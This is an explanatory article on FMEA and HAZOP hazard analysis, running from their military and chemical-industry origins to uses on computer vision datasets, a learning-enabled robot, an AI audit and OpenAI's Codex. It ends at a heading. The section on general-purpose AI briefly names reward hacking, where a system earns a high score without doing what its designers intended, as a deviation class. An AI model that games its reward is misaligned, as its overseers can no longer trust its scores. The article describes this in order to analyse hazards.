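# FMEA and HAZOP hazard analysis applied to machine learning

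## How FMEA and HAZOP began and how each works

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are procedures for finding out, before an accident, how an engineered system can go wrong. In an FMEA, engineers list the parts of a system or the steps of a process, how each can fail, and what each failure would cause. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design section by section and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow or temperature departed from its intended value. FMEA came from the US military and HAZOP from the British chemical industry, and for decades engineers used them mainly on physical equipment such as aircraft, cars, chemical plants and drilling rigs. More recently, researchers have tried them on machine learning, where a system's behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules a designer wrote. Whether the procedures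 work there depends on what an analyst must know at the start, which is easiest to see with the physical equipment they were invented for.

### FMEA: from a 1949 military procedure to the car industry

Engineers usually trace FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949, though probably few of them have read it. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a quality engineers' forum, Jimmy123 asked who had seen the document, and nobody could produce a copy. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also dates FMEA to 1949 but found that published sources differ on both the date and the organisation responsible.

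The publicly available successor is MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*. It describes FMECA, an extended version of FMEA that also rates how critical each failure is. Its cover, dated 24 November 1980, lists the two standards it replaced, from 1974 and 1977, but not the 1949 procedure. Later papers sometimes date MIL-STD-1629A to 1949, the year of the earlier procedure.

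FMEA spread beyond the armed forces. NASA engineers adapted it in the 1960s for the Apollo flights to the moon, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry. In September 1967, SAE International published a twelve-page version for civil aviation, *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. Car makers followed. Barsalou found that Ford and Toyota were both using FMEA before 1977, the year Ford is often said to have created it. The military standard was withdrawn in August 1998, according to the Standards.ie catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980).

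### HAZOP: a phenol plant and an explosion

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then the largest British chemical company, when its new plants were quickly getting larger and working badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that serious fires killed people in 1965, 1966 and 1967, and that ICI appointed its first technical safety adviser, Trevor Kletz, in 1968.

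Many people credit Kletz with inventing HAZOP, but he denied it. He told Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, that a production manager, Ken Gee, applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. The study took three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that the designers had not foreseen. Rausand (2005) dates this groundwork to 1963, Crawley to 1964. Crawley instead credits Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, who led the first trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968. In all these accounts, HAZOP began at ICI in the 1960s and grew out of the study of working methods, not accident statistics.

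The method stayed inside ICI for some years. Courses on it had just opened to outsiders when an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England killed 28 people on 1 June 1974. SCI reports that the courses were fully booked afterwards. *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* dates the first Australian studies to 1976, and the Chemical Industries Association published the first guide in 1977. The offshore oil industry had adopted the method by the end of the decade. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for it, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised the standard in 2016.

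### One row of an FMEA

In an invented plant, a reactor makes a chemical by a reaction that gives off heat, and a pump pushes cooling water through a jacket around the vessel at 200 litres a minute and 20°C. If the heat isn't removed, the reaction speeds up, gives off more heat, and can burst the vessel.

Under the 1980 standard, the analyst first defines what each item in the system does, in which phases of operation, and what counts as a failure, in terms of measured performance and allowable limits. The analyst then draws block diagrams to show which items depend on which. Next, the analyst takes the items one at a time and lists their failure modes, the specific ways each can fail to do its job. The Department of Defense prescribes seven conditions to check so that the list does not depend on memory. For the pump, these are starting too early, not starting when it should, running on and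 off, not stopping when it should, losing its output while running, delivering too little, and failing in some other way specific to its design.

The analyst then traces the effect of each failure mode on the item itself, the next larger unit, and the whole system. The analyst also judges severity by the worst outcome that could follow, notes how an operator would detect the failure, and proposes a correction. Here is the pump's row for the fifth condition, with the three scores that manufacturers commonly add.

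| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Deliver 200 litres of water a minute to the reactor jacket |
| Failure mode | Output stops while the reactor is running |
| Effect | No pressure at the pump outlet; the water in the jacket stands still; the reactor overheats and may burst |
| Cause | A worn bearing seizes |
| Control | Monthly vibration check; low-flow alarm in the control room |
| Severity | 10 (may kill) |
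| Occurrence | 2 (rare) |
| Detection | 3 (the alarm makes it easy to notice) |
| Risk Priority Number | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 |

The Risk Priority Number (RPN) is the product of the three scores. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is *hard* to detect. The military standard has no RPN and instead sorts failures into four severity categories, from Category I (death or the loss of the aircraft, tank or ship) to Category IV (no more than an unplanned repair). Its criticality analysis then ranks the failures by severity and probability combined.

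An FMEA row usually starts from a piece of hardware. The standard also allows a functional approach for systems too complex or too unfinished for an analyst to single out the hardware. In that approach, the analyst lists the outputs the system should produce and asks how each could fail. Under both approaches, every row begins with an item or function that fails.

Using the finished worksheet matters as much as filling it in well. In the foreword to its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense admits that probably the greatest criticism of the method is that it has seldom improved a design, and blames analysts who worked too late and apart from the designers.

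### Three rows of a HAZOP

A HAZOP of the same plant needs a team, a leader and a note-taker. They divide the drawings into short sections and state the design intent of each, such as circulating water through the jacket at 200 litres a minute and 20°C. The leader then combines a parameter of the section, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with a guide word, a short prompt that suggests a departure from the intent. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts a list of eleven guide words from the 2001 edition of IEC 61882: *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse*, *other than*, *early*, *late*, *before* and *after*. The leader skips pairs that make no sense, such as "no temperature".

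Each pair that makes sense is a deviation. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, notes existing safeguards and decides whether to act.

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops; strainer blocks; someone leaves a valve shut after maintenance | Reactor overheats and may burst | Low-flow alarm | Add a trip that cuts off the raw materials when flow stops |
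| Reverse flow | Pump stops while other users keep the return pipe under pressure, and the non-return valve sticks open | Warm water runs back into the supply; pump spins backwards | Non-return valve | Test the valve every year |
| More temperature | Cooling-tower fan stops; very hot weather | Reactor overheats slowly although flow is normal | Operator reads a thermometer once a shift | Add a high-temperature alarm on the water supply |

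Lihou's *Hazard & Operability Studies*, a consultant's guide that also uses a cooling-water pump, states how HAZOP differs from FMEA: failure of the pump "would be a cause, not a deviation". The seized bearing that filled a whole row of the FMEA is one of three causes in the first row of the HAZOP, and it appears again in the second. In the third row, the pump is in perfect order and the flow is exactly 200 litres a minute, but the reactor still overheats. An FMEA of the whole plant would find the broken fan if someone had listed the fan as a part. It would have more trouble with the hot weather, since no part has failed. FMEA has the advantage with a worn bearing, which can go for months without changing flow, pressure or temperature. A HAZOP team that thinks only in those parameters has no reason to look at the bearing until it seizes. Guiochet accordingly places FMECA at the later stages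 of development, where the interest is in reliability, and HAZOP at the very beginning.

Lihou adds that the team should ignore existing safeguards when it works out the consequences, a rule that beginners break. Suppose a valve closes by itself and an alarm sounds in the control room. If the team writes "minimal consequences" because of the alarm, it may never find out that the pipe upstream will burst within three minutes, which makes the alarm nearly useless.

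The quality of a HAZOP study depends heavily on the people who take part. Crawley, who has long experience of HAZOP, describes leaders in the 1980s with a few days' training who read out parameters and guide words in a staccato manner, note-takers who did not understand the technology, and companies that held the meetings but neglected the resulting actions. Crawley thinks a good leader encourages a member who shakes their head to speak, and stops the session when the team tires, which can happen within five minutes.

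Crawley cites the Clyde oil platform as evidence that HAZOP is worth the effort. A HAZOP of its drilling system in 1984 found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, so the engineers made the seal deeper. The Deepwater Horizon rig had an off-the-shelf vessel of the same kind, and in the 2010 disaster its seal blew out and let gas into the drilling area. This is a single case that an advocate chose with hindsight, but it shows that engineers using HAZOP found a real weakness decades before it contributed to a catastrophe elsewhere.

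### The arithmetic of the Risk Priority Number

A second row in the FMEA for the same pump could cover a shaft seal that drips and leaves a puddle on the floor. The worst outcome is that someone slips, so the team scores severity at 3. It scores occurrence at 4 because seals drip fairly often, and detection at 5 because a guard hides the drip until the weekly inspection. The RPN is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, the same as for the seized bearing. A team that prioritizes failures by RPN will therefore treat the dripping seal as equal to the seized bearing, which may kill someone.

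*An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) lists such ties among researchers' main complaints about the RPN. Ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 have only 120 different products. Twenty-four combinations have a product of 60, and their severity scores range from 1 to 10.

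The ties come from multiplying scores that are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad, so the resulting trade-offs are arbitrary. If the plant fits a better flow alarm and the bearing's detection score drops from 3 to 2, its RPN falls to 40, well below the dripping seal's. The alarm is a real improvement, but it hardly makes the leak more urgent than the bearing.

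In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA), the German car makers' association, published a joint handbook that divides FMEA into seven steps: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. In the fifth step, a team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, then looks up the combination in a table that gives an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. The table replaces the car industry's earlier practice of multiplying the three scores into a risk priority number.

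Oancea and colleagues argue that the change leads to clearer and more consistent decisions. A table lets its makers decide case by case how much a severity of 10 should count, rather than leaving that to arithmetic. Ties remain, because 1,000 combinations now share three levels. The scores are also no better founded than before. In the system that Oancea and colleagues built for a laser-cutting line, experts supply the risk ratings at the outset and the software treats them as fixed. Richard Harpster, who has published a case against the handbook, criticizes it further in a comment under Barsalou's article. He calls the handbook an adoption of a flawed German method, not a merger of two traditions, and suspects that selling FMEA software was part of the purpose.

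### What both methods take for granted

FMEA and HAZOP are component-level methods that work from the parts of a system to the whole, so an analyst who uses them assumes that the system divides into parts with separate functions. The cooling circuit clearly does, since the pump moves water, the valve stops it, the strainer cleans it, and a drawing shows where each part begins and ends. Even so, the division is partly the analyst's choice. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA on text-to-image systems and warn in *Beyond the ML Model* that the results can differ drastically with the scope the analyst picks. The Department of Defense also limited the scope of its 1980 standard, which "does not apply to software".

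Both methods also need a statement of what each part is meant to do. Without a stated intent such as "200 litres a minute at 20°C", an FMEA has no failure to record and a HAZOP has no deviation to examine. Engineers often leave some of this intent unstated, and a good study makes it explicit. Lihou gives corrosion as an example. Designers don't write down that a pipe should not corrode, but they all assume that it will last a certain number of years, so corrosion faster than that lifetime allows is a deviation from the intent.

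A third assumption is that people can list the ways a system can fail. The seven conditions and the eleven guide words are meant to make that list as complete as possible, and each set has a catch-all for the unforeseen ("other unique failure conditions" among the conditions, "other than" among the guide words). But the lists can get long: in Guiochet's study of a robot that helps patients stand up, a single task with nine conditions and six guide words gave 54 possible deviations. Even so, Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. Crawley describes a water tank that collapsed on an offshore platform, and thinks a HAZOP beforehand would "probably not" have caught the problem. Investigators found the cause only by running a HAZOP afterwards. A slope in the vent pipe had let water collect, the water sealed the pipe, and a vacuum crushed the tank.

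Finally, both methods assume that an analyst can trace each effect through the system and rate it, usually for one failure at a time. The 1980 standard requires the analyst to treat each failure as the only one in the system, with some exceptions. Notably, when a failure can't be detected, the analyst must also consider what a second failure would add to it. The rule is reasonable for worn bearings, since two rare and independent breakdowns seldom coincide, but not when one cause can produce several failures together. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) carried out a conventional HAZOP of the gate that releases excess water from a dam and found 18 deviations across five parameters. They then reviewed the results for cyberattacks and found that an intruder could cause several deviations at once, in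 combinations that the ordinary safeguards would not detect. In the cooling circuit, such an intruder could stop the pump and hold the flow reading at 200.

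## HAZOP applied to computer vision and to learned components

Nobody can list every image that a vision system should interpret correctly. Even a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 10^739,811 possible versions. Developers therefore test vision systems on datasets, collections of images with known correct answers, and hope that these include the difficult cases. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) used HAZOP to identify these cases. They had noticed that algorithms with high scores on public benchmarks often did rather poorly in the real world, and that people rarely evaluated the benchmark datasets.

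### Vision as a flow of information

The team considered FMEA but chose HAZOP, arguing that HAZOP suits systems that analysts know little about at the start and that its guide words are a source of ideas that FMEA lacks.

The team treated vision as a flow of information. Light carries information about a scene to a camera, the camera turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm interprets the data. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information in this flow, so it lowers the system's performance but need not hurt anyone. The team divided the flow into seven sections, called "locations": the light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They recorded each hazard at the location where it first arises, even if the damage only shows in the algorithm's output.

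Each location has its own parameters. The medium's parameters, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The team started with the seven basic guide words, such as "no", "more" and "part of", and added ten for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" for regular patterns and "faster/slower" for movement. Altogether, 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Several people worked through each location separately and then compared results. The analysis took a year and involved nine computer vision experts, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. It produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because the experts could find several meanings in one combination.

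| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects come out too bright |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The algorithm finds no reliable matches |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
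| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in the dark |

The entry for texture matters most in stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras side by side. The algorithm finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them (the disparity). If the cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, the distance in metres is 350 divided by the disparity in pixels. A point with a disparity of 7 pixels is therefore 50 metres away. If the algorithm measures 5 pixels instead, it places the point 70 metres away.

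The guide word "no", applied to an object's texture, could describe a smooth white wall. Every patch of the wall in the left picture resembles every patch in the right one, so the algorithm cannot reliably match them, and its distance estimate is little better than a guess. As with the hot weather in the cooling circuit, no part has failed, so an FMEA would have trouble finding this hazard.

### The stereo-vision test

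To check whether the entries describe real difficulties, six experts reviewed all 947 for stereo vision. They judged 289 relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the existing test images. They then searched three well-known datasets for the 289 relevant hazards.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
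| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI covered the most hazards of the three datasets, but even it lacked about three quarters of the relevant ones. Its lead is unsurprising, since it has by far the most images and comes from the least controlled setting. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the camera sensor. These gaps were probably the most useful result for anyone building a dataset, because each missing entry roughly describes an image that should be added.

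The experts also outlined the hazardous areas in the images. The team ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels. The error rate in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the dataset.

A small patch might give a higher error rate than a whole image for reasons unrelated to hazards, so the team compared four masks, which select the pixels to count: the exact outline, a box of the same size around the same centre, a box of that size at a random place in the image, and nearly the whole image. The random boxes gave about the same error rates as the whole image, while the boxes centred on the hazards gave rates close to those of the exact outlines. The error rates therefore depended on where the experts had drawn the outlines, not on how small the areas were.

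The KITTI figures are weaker evidence. Counting errors requires the true distance at each pixel, known as the ground truth, which KITTI measured with a laser scanner. Reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces are hard for both laser scanners and stereo algorithms to measure. Only 37% of the pixels inside KITTI's outlines had ground truth, against more than 90% in the Middlebury datasets, and the missing pixels may well have been among the hardest. The lowest and highest ratios, 1.05 and 2.23, both come from KITTI. The Middlebury ratios range from 1.15 to 1.97.

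Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), reports a stricter version of the test, with 100 random boxes for each outline. The ratios ranged from 1.07 to 2.31. The difference between the outlined areas and the whole image was statistically significant for five of the six algorithms, but could have been due to chance for the sixth.

The test shows that experts with the checklist can identify the parts of an image where algorithms do badly. No group of experts tried the same task without the checklist, so we can't tell whether they needed it. People who work on stereo vision already know that blank walls and mirrors cause trouble. The hazards they would have forgotten are a better justification for a year of HAZOP, but the test didn't measure those separately.

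The study also provides little evidence about learned systems. All six image-matching algorithms were designed by hand rather than learned from data. The algorithm was only one of the seven locations, so most of the analysis concerned what reaches the algorithm, not what happens inside it. Entries about the algorithm can also be much vaguer than those about light and lenses. In one that Zendel reprints, applying the guide word "part of" to the algorithm's models yields "models are incomplete", with wrong detections as the result. That is true of almost any vision system, and a tester can't work out from it which picture to take.

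### From the checklist to trained networks

The focus on inputs does, however, let testers use the checklist on a neural network without knowing how it works inside. A white wall is present in the image whether a person wrote the matching rules or a network learned them. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) moved in this direction in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, with a version of the checklist written for stereo vision. It had 117 entries, 50 of which appeared in none of the datasets they examined. The missing entries included a camera between two facing mirrors and a lens with a crack across it. The algorithms they tested included MC-CNN, which uses a neural network trained to compare patches of two images. For every algorithm, images with hazards were more common among the difficult ones.

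In 2018, Zendel and others used the checklist to build WildDash, a benchmark for networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. They chose dashcam pictures from around the world and grouped the relevant hazards into ten clusters, such as blur, overexposure, particles (fog, rain and snow) and unusual road coverings. They did this partly because there were too few pictures to test every hazard separately, and because a blurred picture doesn't show whether the car was moving too fast or the lens was out of focus. The clusters therefore lose some of a HAZOP's ability to trace an effect to its source.

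The benchmark had 141 ordinary test images and 15 "negative" ones, including an aquarium and an upside-down street, for which a good system should detect that it can't give a reliable answer. The team trained three networks and scored them by mean intersection over union. For each label, this metric divides the area that both the network and the correct answer assign to the label by the area that either assigns to it. The results are averaged over the labels, here on a scale of 0 to 100. A network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of streets in German and Swiss cities, scored 63.8 on new images from that dataset and 15.4 on WildDash.

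For each cluster, the team sorted the images by whether the hazard was absent, low or high, and combined the three scores into one number:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

The published formula swaps "none" and "high", but the published results match this version. The strongest of the three networks scored 32.2 on images without overexposure, 23.5 on slightly overexposed images, and 17.0 on badly overexposed ones. The impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 0.47, a loss of almost half.

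This measure makes hazards look harmful even when the evidence is weak. The score for "low" is in both the numerator and the denominator, so the impact can never fall below zero, and chance differences between small groups of images count as harm. Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, got an impact of 0.05 although images with it scored higher than images without it.

WildDash 2, published in 2022, had 5,032 scenes and added significance tests. For a network trained on another street dataset, seven of the ten clusters had a statistically significant effect. Unusual road coverings caused the largest loss, 47%, followed by particles at 30%. In 2018 those two clusters had impacts of only 0.08 and 0.03. The networks and scoring methods differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change suggests that the first benchmark was too small to rank hazards reliably. Further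 training on WildDash 2 images cut the loss from road coverings to 21%. By 2023 the checklist had grown to 1,470 entries.

### Applying HAZOP to the learned component

WildDash can show that overexposure harms a network, but not what in the network or its training makes it vulnerable. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried to extend HAZOP to those causes in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their case study was an underwater robot that finds a dock with a camera and YOLO, a neural network that detects objects in images. The analysis covered only the robot's perception, not the learned component that planned its movements.

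They analysed the robot at three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data passing between parts. The machine-learning lifecycle level covers the work of building the network, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing settings for training. The inner level covers the network itself. If the network has no more than five layers, each layer is a section of the HAZOP, and in a larger one each section is a block of several layers. The team also added guide words such as "wrong", "invalid" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered. These are three of their entries:

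| Level | Deviation | Hazard | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | Robot follows an erratic path | Camera briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Lifecycle | Wrong label | Network makes inaccurate predictions | Someone labels images incorrectly | Check the labels |
| Inner | Wrong extraction of features | Network gives wrong outputs | Developers chose a wrong training setting | Use explanation tools to locate the fault |

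The entries get less specific towards the bottom. The system entry is a good example of ordinary HAZOP, since acoustic guidance helps regardless of why the camera data are missing. The lifecycle entry adds to this, because an analyst who looked only at the finished robot would have no reason to ask who labelled the pictures. At the inner level, however, "wrong extraction" has no design intent to deviate from, because no designer specified which features each block should extract. The analyst therefore can't recognise a deviation until the output is wrong. Another inner entry gives too few layers as the cause of imprecise extraction and more layers as the remedy, which a practitioner could suggest without a HAZOP.

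Connecting the levels was also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that an analyst who finds "no action" at the system level checks for a causal link with "no localisation" lower down, but they concede that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities, but its numbers are only illustrative, and they call its practical use an open challenge. They report no test like the stereo one to show whether the listed hazards occur in the robot. They allow analysts to skip the inner level if remedies at the higher levels deal with every hazard, which seems sensible given how little the inner level adds.

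A more recent adaptation analyzes the services a robot provides rather than the layers of a network. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts SHARD, a method that applies guide words to the information passing between parts of a computer-based system. A service may involve sensing, deciding or acting, and analysts ask, for example, what would happen if the robot never provided it. They can ask this even if nobody understands how the robot decides. However, the method depends on their understanding of the system as a whole, and the analysis can lose much of its value if that understanding is wrong.

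### Deviation classes for general-purpose AI

Unlike the underwater robot, a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single intended use from which to deviate. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) propose starting from broad ways in which such models go wrong, which they call deviation classes. These include distributional shift, where the data a system meets differ from its training data, and reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Developers of the general model would supply the classes, and engineers building a product on it would work out what each could mean in their setting.

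Their example is a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. "Distributional shift" is too general to act on, so the engineers ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since smaller signs are harder to detect from far away. Each answer could point to a specific hazard, such as braking too late. The drop in the network's score from 63.8 on Central European streets to 15.4 on WildDash suggests that the class is worth including, although WildDash pictures are also harder in other ways.

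Unlike Qi and colleagues, McDermid and colleagues don't need to divide the network into parts. They still need a statement of intent, and they describe the idea as speculative because engineers can state the intent of a conventional system much more precisely. Some dangers also fit the scheme badly. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, the harm could spread far beyond any one product, so McDermid and colleagues would analyse such dangers separately. They give no worked application.

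The amount of work is another obstacle. CV-HAZOP took nine experts a year, and the result lasted because the behavior of light and lenses does not change. General-purpose models change quickly, and McDermid and colleagues consider manual analysis intractable at that scale and pace. They want tools that inject simulated deviations into models, and suggest that general-purpose AI could search for new deviation classes.

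*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses guide words to test whether the people who make safety decisions understand the system, so the exercise excludes automated assistance. Participants have 90 minutes to go through a system with prompts such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" and find objections that nobody has yet recorded. In another exercise, someone plants two or three substantive errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are.

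## Failure analysis in an AI audit framework and in OpenAI's study of Codex

HAZOP came to machine learning through computer vision research, and FMEA came partly through company governance. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure that included an FMEA for a company's own staff to audit an AI product before launch. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used FMEA to look for ethical risks in AI products on a commercial scale.

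They argued that a product can pass ordinary quality checks and still do harm, much as a power station can run reliably while it pollutes. External auditors usually arrive after launch and see only the product's outputs. Internal auditors can also see the training data and unfinished versions of the model, and they arrive early enough to stop the project.

### An FMEA inside an internal audit

The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose declared principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One of its clients wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

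During scoping, the auditors review what the product is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply. They barely examine the system itself. The booth looks harmless at this point, since the worst they expect is that some customers miss out or leave dissatisfied.

The FMEA begins in the mapping stage. The auditors record who is building what, interview the developers, and list failure modes, drawing on known problems with similar data and models. They notice that the booth could exclude people who do not smile in the expected way, such as some people with autism, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and people who want a serious portrait.

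Next, the auditors collect the documents ("artifacts") that the developers should have produced, including a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes a dataset's contents and how they were collected. The booth's detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so older customers may be at a disadvantage. The model card also identifies a possible misuse, treating a smile as proof that someone is happy.

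The auditors then use the FMEA to decide what to test first. They run the detector on images chosen to make it fail in the ways they have listed, and update the FMEA with the results. In the example, the detector performs worse for some under-represented groups.

The auditors finish the FMEA in the reflection stage and agree on remedies with the developers. For the booth, they could retrain the detector on more varied faces, or leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The second remedy is probably more dependable, because it also protects customers whom nobody thought to test. Company X could then approve the booth. Its other hypothetical client wants software to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a child's death. The company could cancel that project as a result of the audit.

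Starting the FMEA this early, with the developers involved, addresses the Department of Defense's old complaint that analysts worked too late and apart from the designers.

### When a failure is a broken principle

Arranged like the pump's row, the booth's main failure would look roughly like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Take the picture when the customer smiles |
| Failure mode | Camera does not respond to some customers' expressions |
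| Effect | The product excludes those customers |
| Cause | Too few similar faces in the training data; a narrow idea of what a smile is |
| Principle at risk | Justice, which for Company X includes fairness and non-discrimination |
| Remedy | More varied training data; automatic trigger off by default |

The pump fails when it delivers less water than its specification requires. Raji and colleagues instead define a failure as a breach of the organisation's declared principles, so the booth can fail even if it meets its specification and has high average accuracy. This definition lets an FMEA cover harms that occur when every part works as designed, which traditional FMEA tends to miss.

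But the principle of "justice" doesn't set the measurable limits that an FMEA needs. If the detector misses 2% of smiles in one group and 5% in another, the auditors can record the difference but cannot tell from the principle whether it is a failure. Raji and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any. A company also writes its own principles, and can make them so vague that almost nothing would breach them.

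The auditors rank the failures using a chart that combines likelihood and severity to rate each risk high, mid or low. They take severity from the interviews and an assessment of the product's social impact, and likelihood from how often a failure occurred in testing. The chart has no detection score, so it avoids the arbitrary trade-offs of a Risk Priority Number (RPN), but detection matters for the booth. A customer whom the camera ignores may walk away, and the company may never hear about it. The likelihood estimates are also doubtful, because testers who deliberately pick difficult faces will see more failures than would occur at a booth in a shopping centre, and they will miss the kinds they did not think to look for.

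Both clients are hypothetical, so the paper provides no evidence that an FMEA finds problems other audits would miss. The booth's uneven performance was unsurprising by 2020, since an outside audit had already found that commercial face-analysis systems made errors much more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become reputation management. They regard internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

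### Testing Codex before rating its hazards

Two years later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of a real product, Codex, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, and programmers could use it through Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent.) The analysis is a system hazard analysis in the style of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety. It is not an FMEA or a HAZOP, although its worksheet looks much like an FMEA's.

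Each row begins with a hazard instead of a failed item or a deviation. Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards in six areas:

- applications of the model
- alignment, meaning how far the model does what its user intends
- design and implementation
- legal oversight
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

They could therefore list hazards that didn't require Codex to fail, such as a hostile government using it to write weapons software.

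To rate a hazard, analysts need some idea of how probable it is. An engineer rating a cooling pump already knows what pumps can and cannot do, but nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its capabilities before rating its hazards. They admit that this order may seem counter-intuitive.

OpenAI's researchers judged Codex by the difficulty of its instructions rather than the complexity of its code. A common measure of code complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, gives some idea of how many bugs to expect but not of how hard the task would be for a person. The researchers therefore varied how much the instructions left for Codex to work out and what kinds of reasoning they required.

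Codex did well when it had to keep track of two or three variables and struggled with four or more. It could write routine machine-learning code but produced no correct solutions to problems in which concurrent processes must coordinate. It worked best when the solution fitted into a single function or module, and could not turn broad requirements, such as those for an aircraft, into a system of many modules.

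These results are a rough basis for estimating probabilities. The team reports no scores or error rates, and an expert had to interpret the outputs. Changing one word in an instruction could also determine whether Codex answered correctly.

### Severity, probability and who decides

Khlaaf and colleagues found that the standard severity categories did not cover the harms a language model can cause, so they wrote new ones. These include manipulation, discrimination and "consequential error", where false information leads people to make damaging decisions.

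| Category | Outcome, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible environmental damage |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error for many people; significant but reversible environmental damage |
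| 3, Major | Injury or consequential error for a few people, or moderate and reversible environmental damage |
| 4, Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

The analysts combine the category with a probability level, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), to get a Hazard Risk Index (HRI) such as 2B. They then look up what the index requires:

| Severity | A, Frequent | B, Probable | C, Occasional | D, Remote | E, Improbable |
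|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3 | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| 4 | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

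"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means upper management decides whether to accept the risk, and "acceptable with review" means management must still look at it. The grid works like the car industry's Action Priority table. It is more explicit than the audit's high, mid and low ratings because each of its ratings requires a particular decision.

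### Two of the ratings

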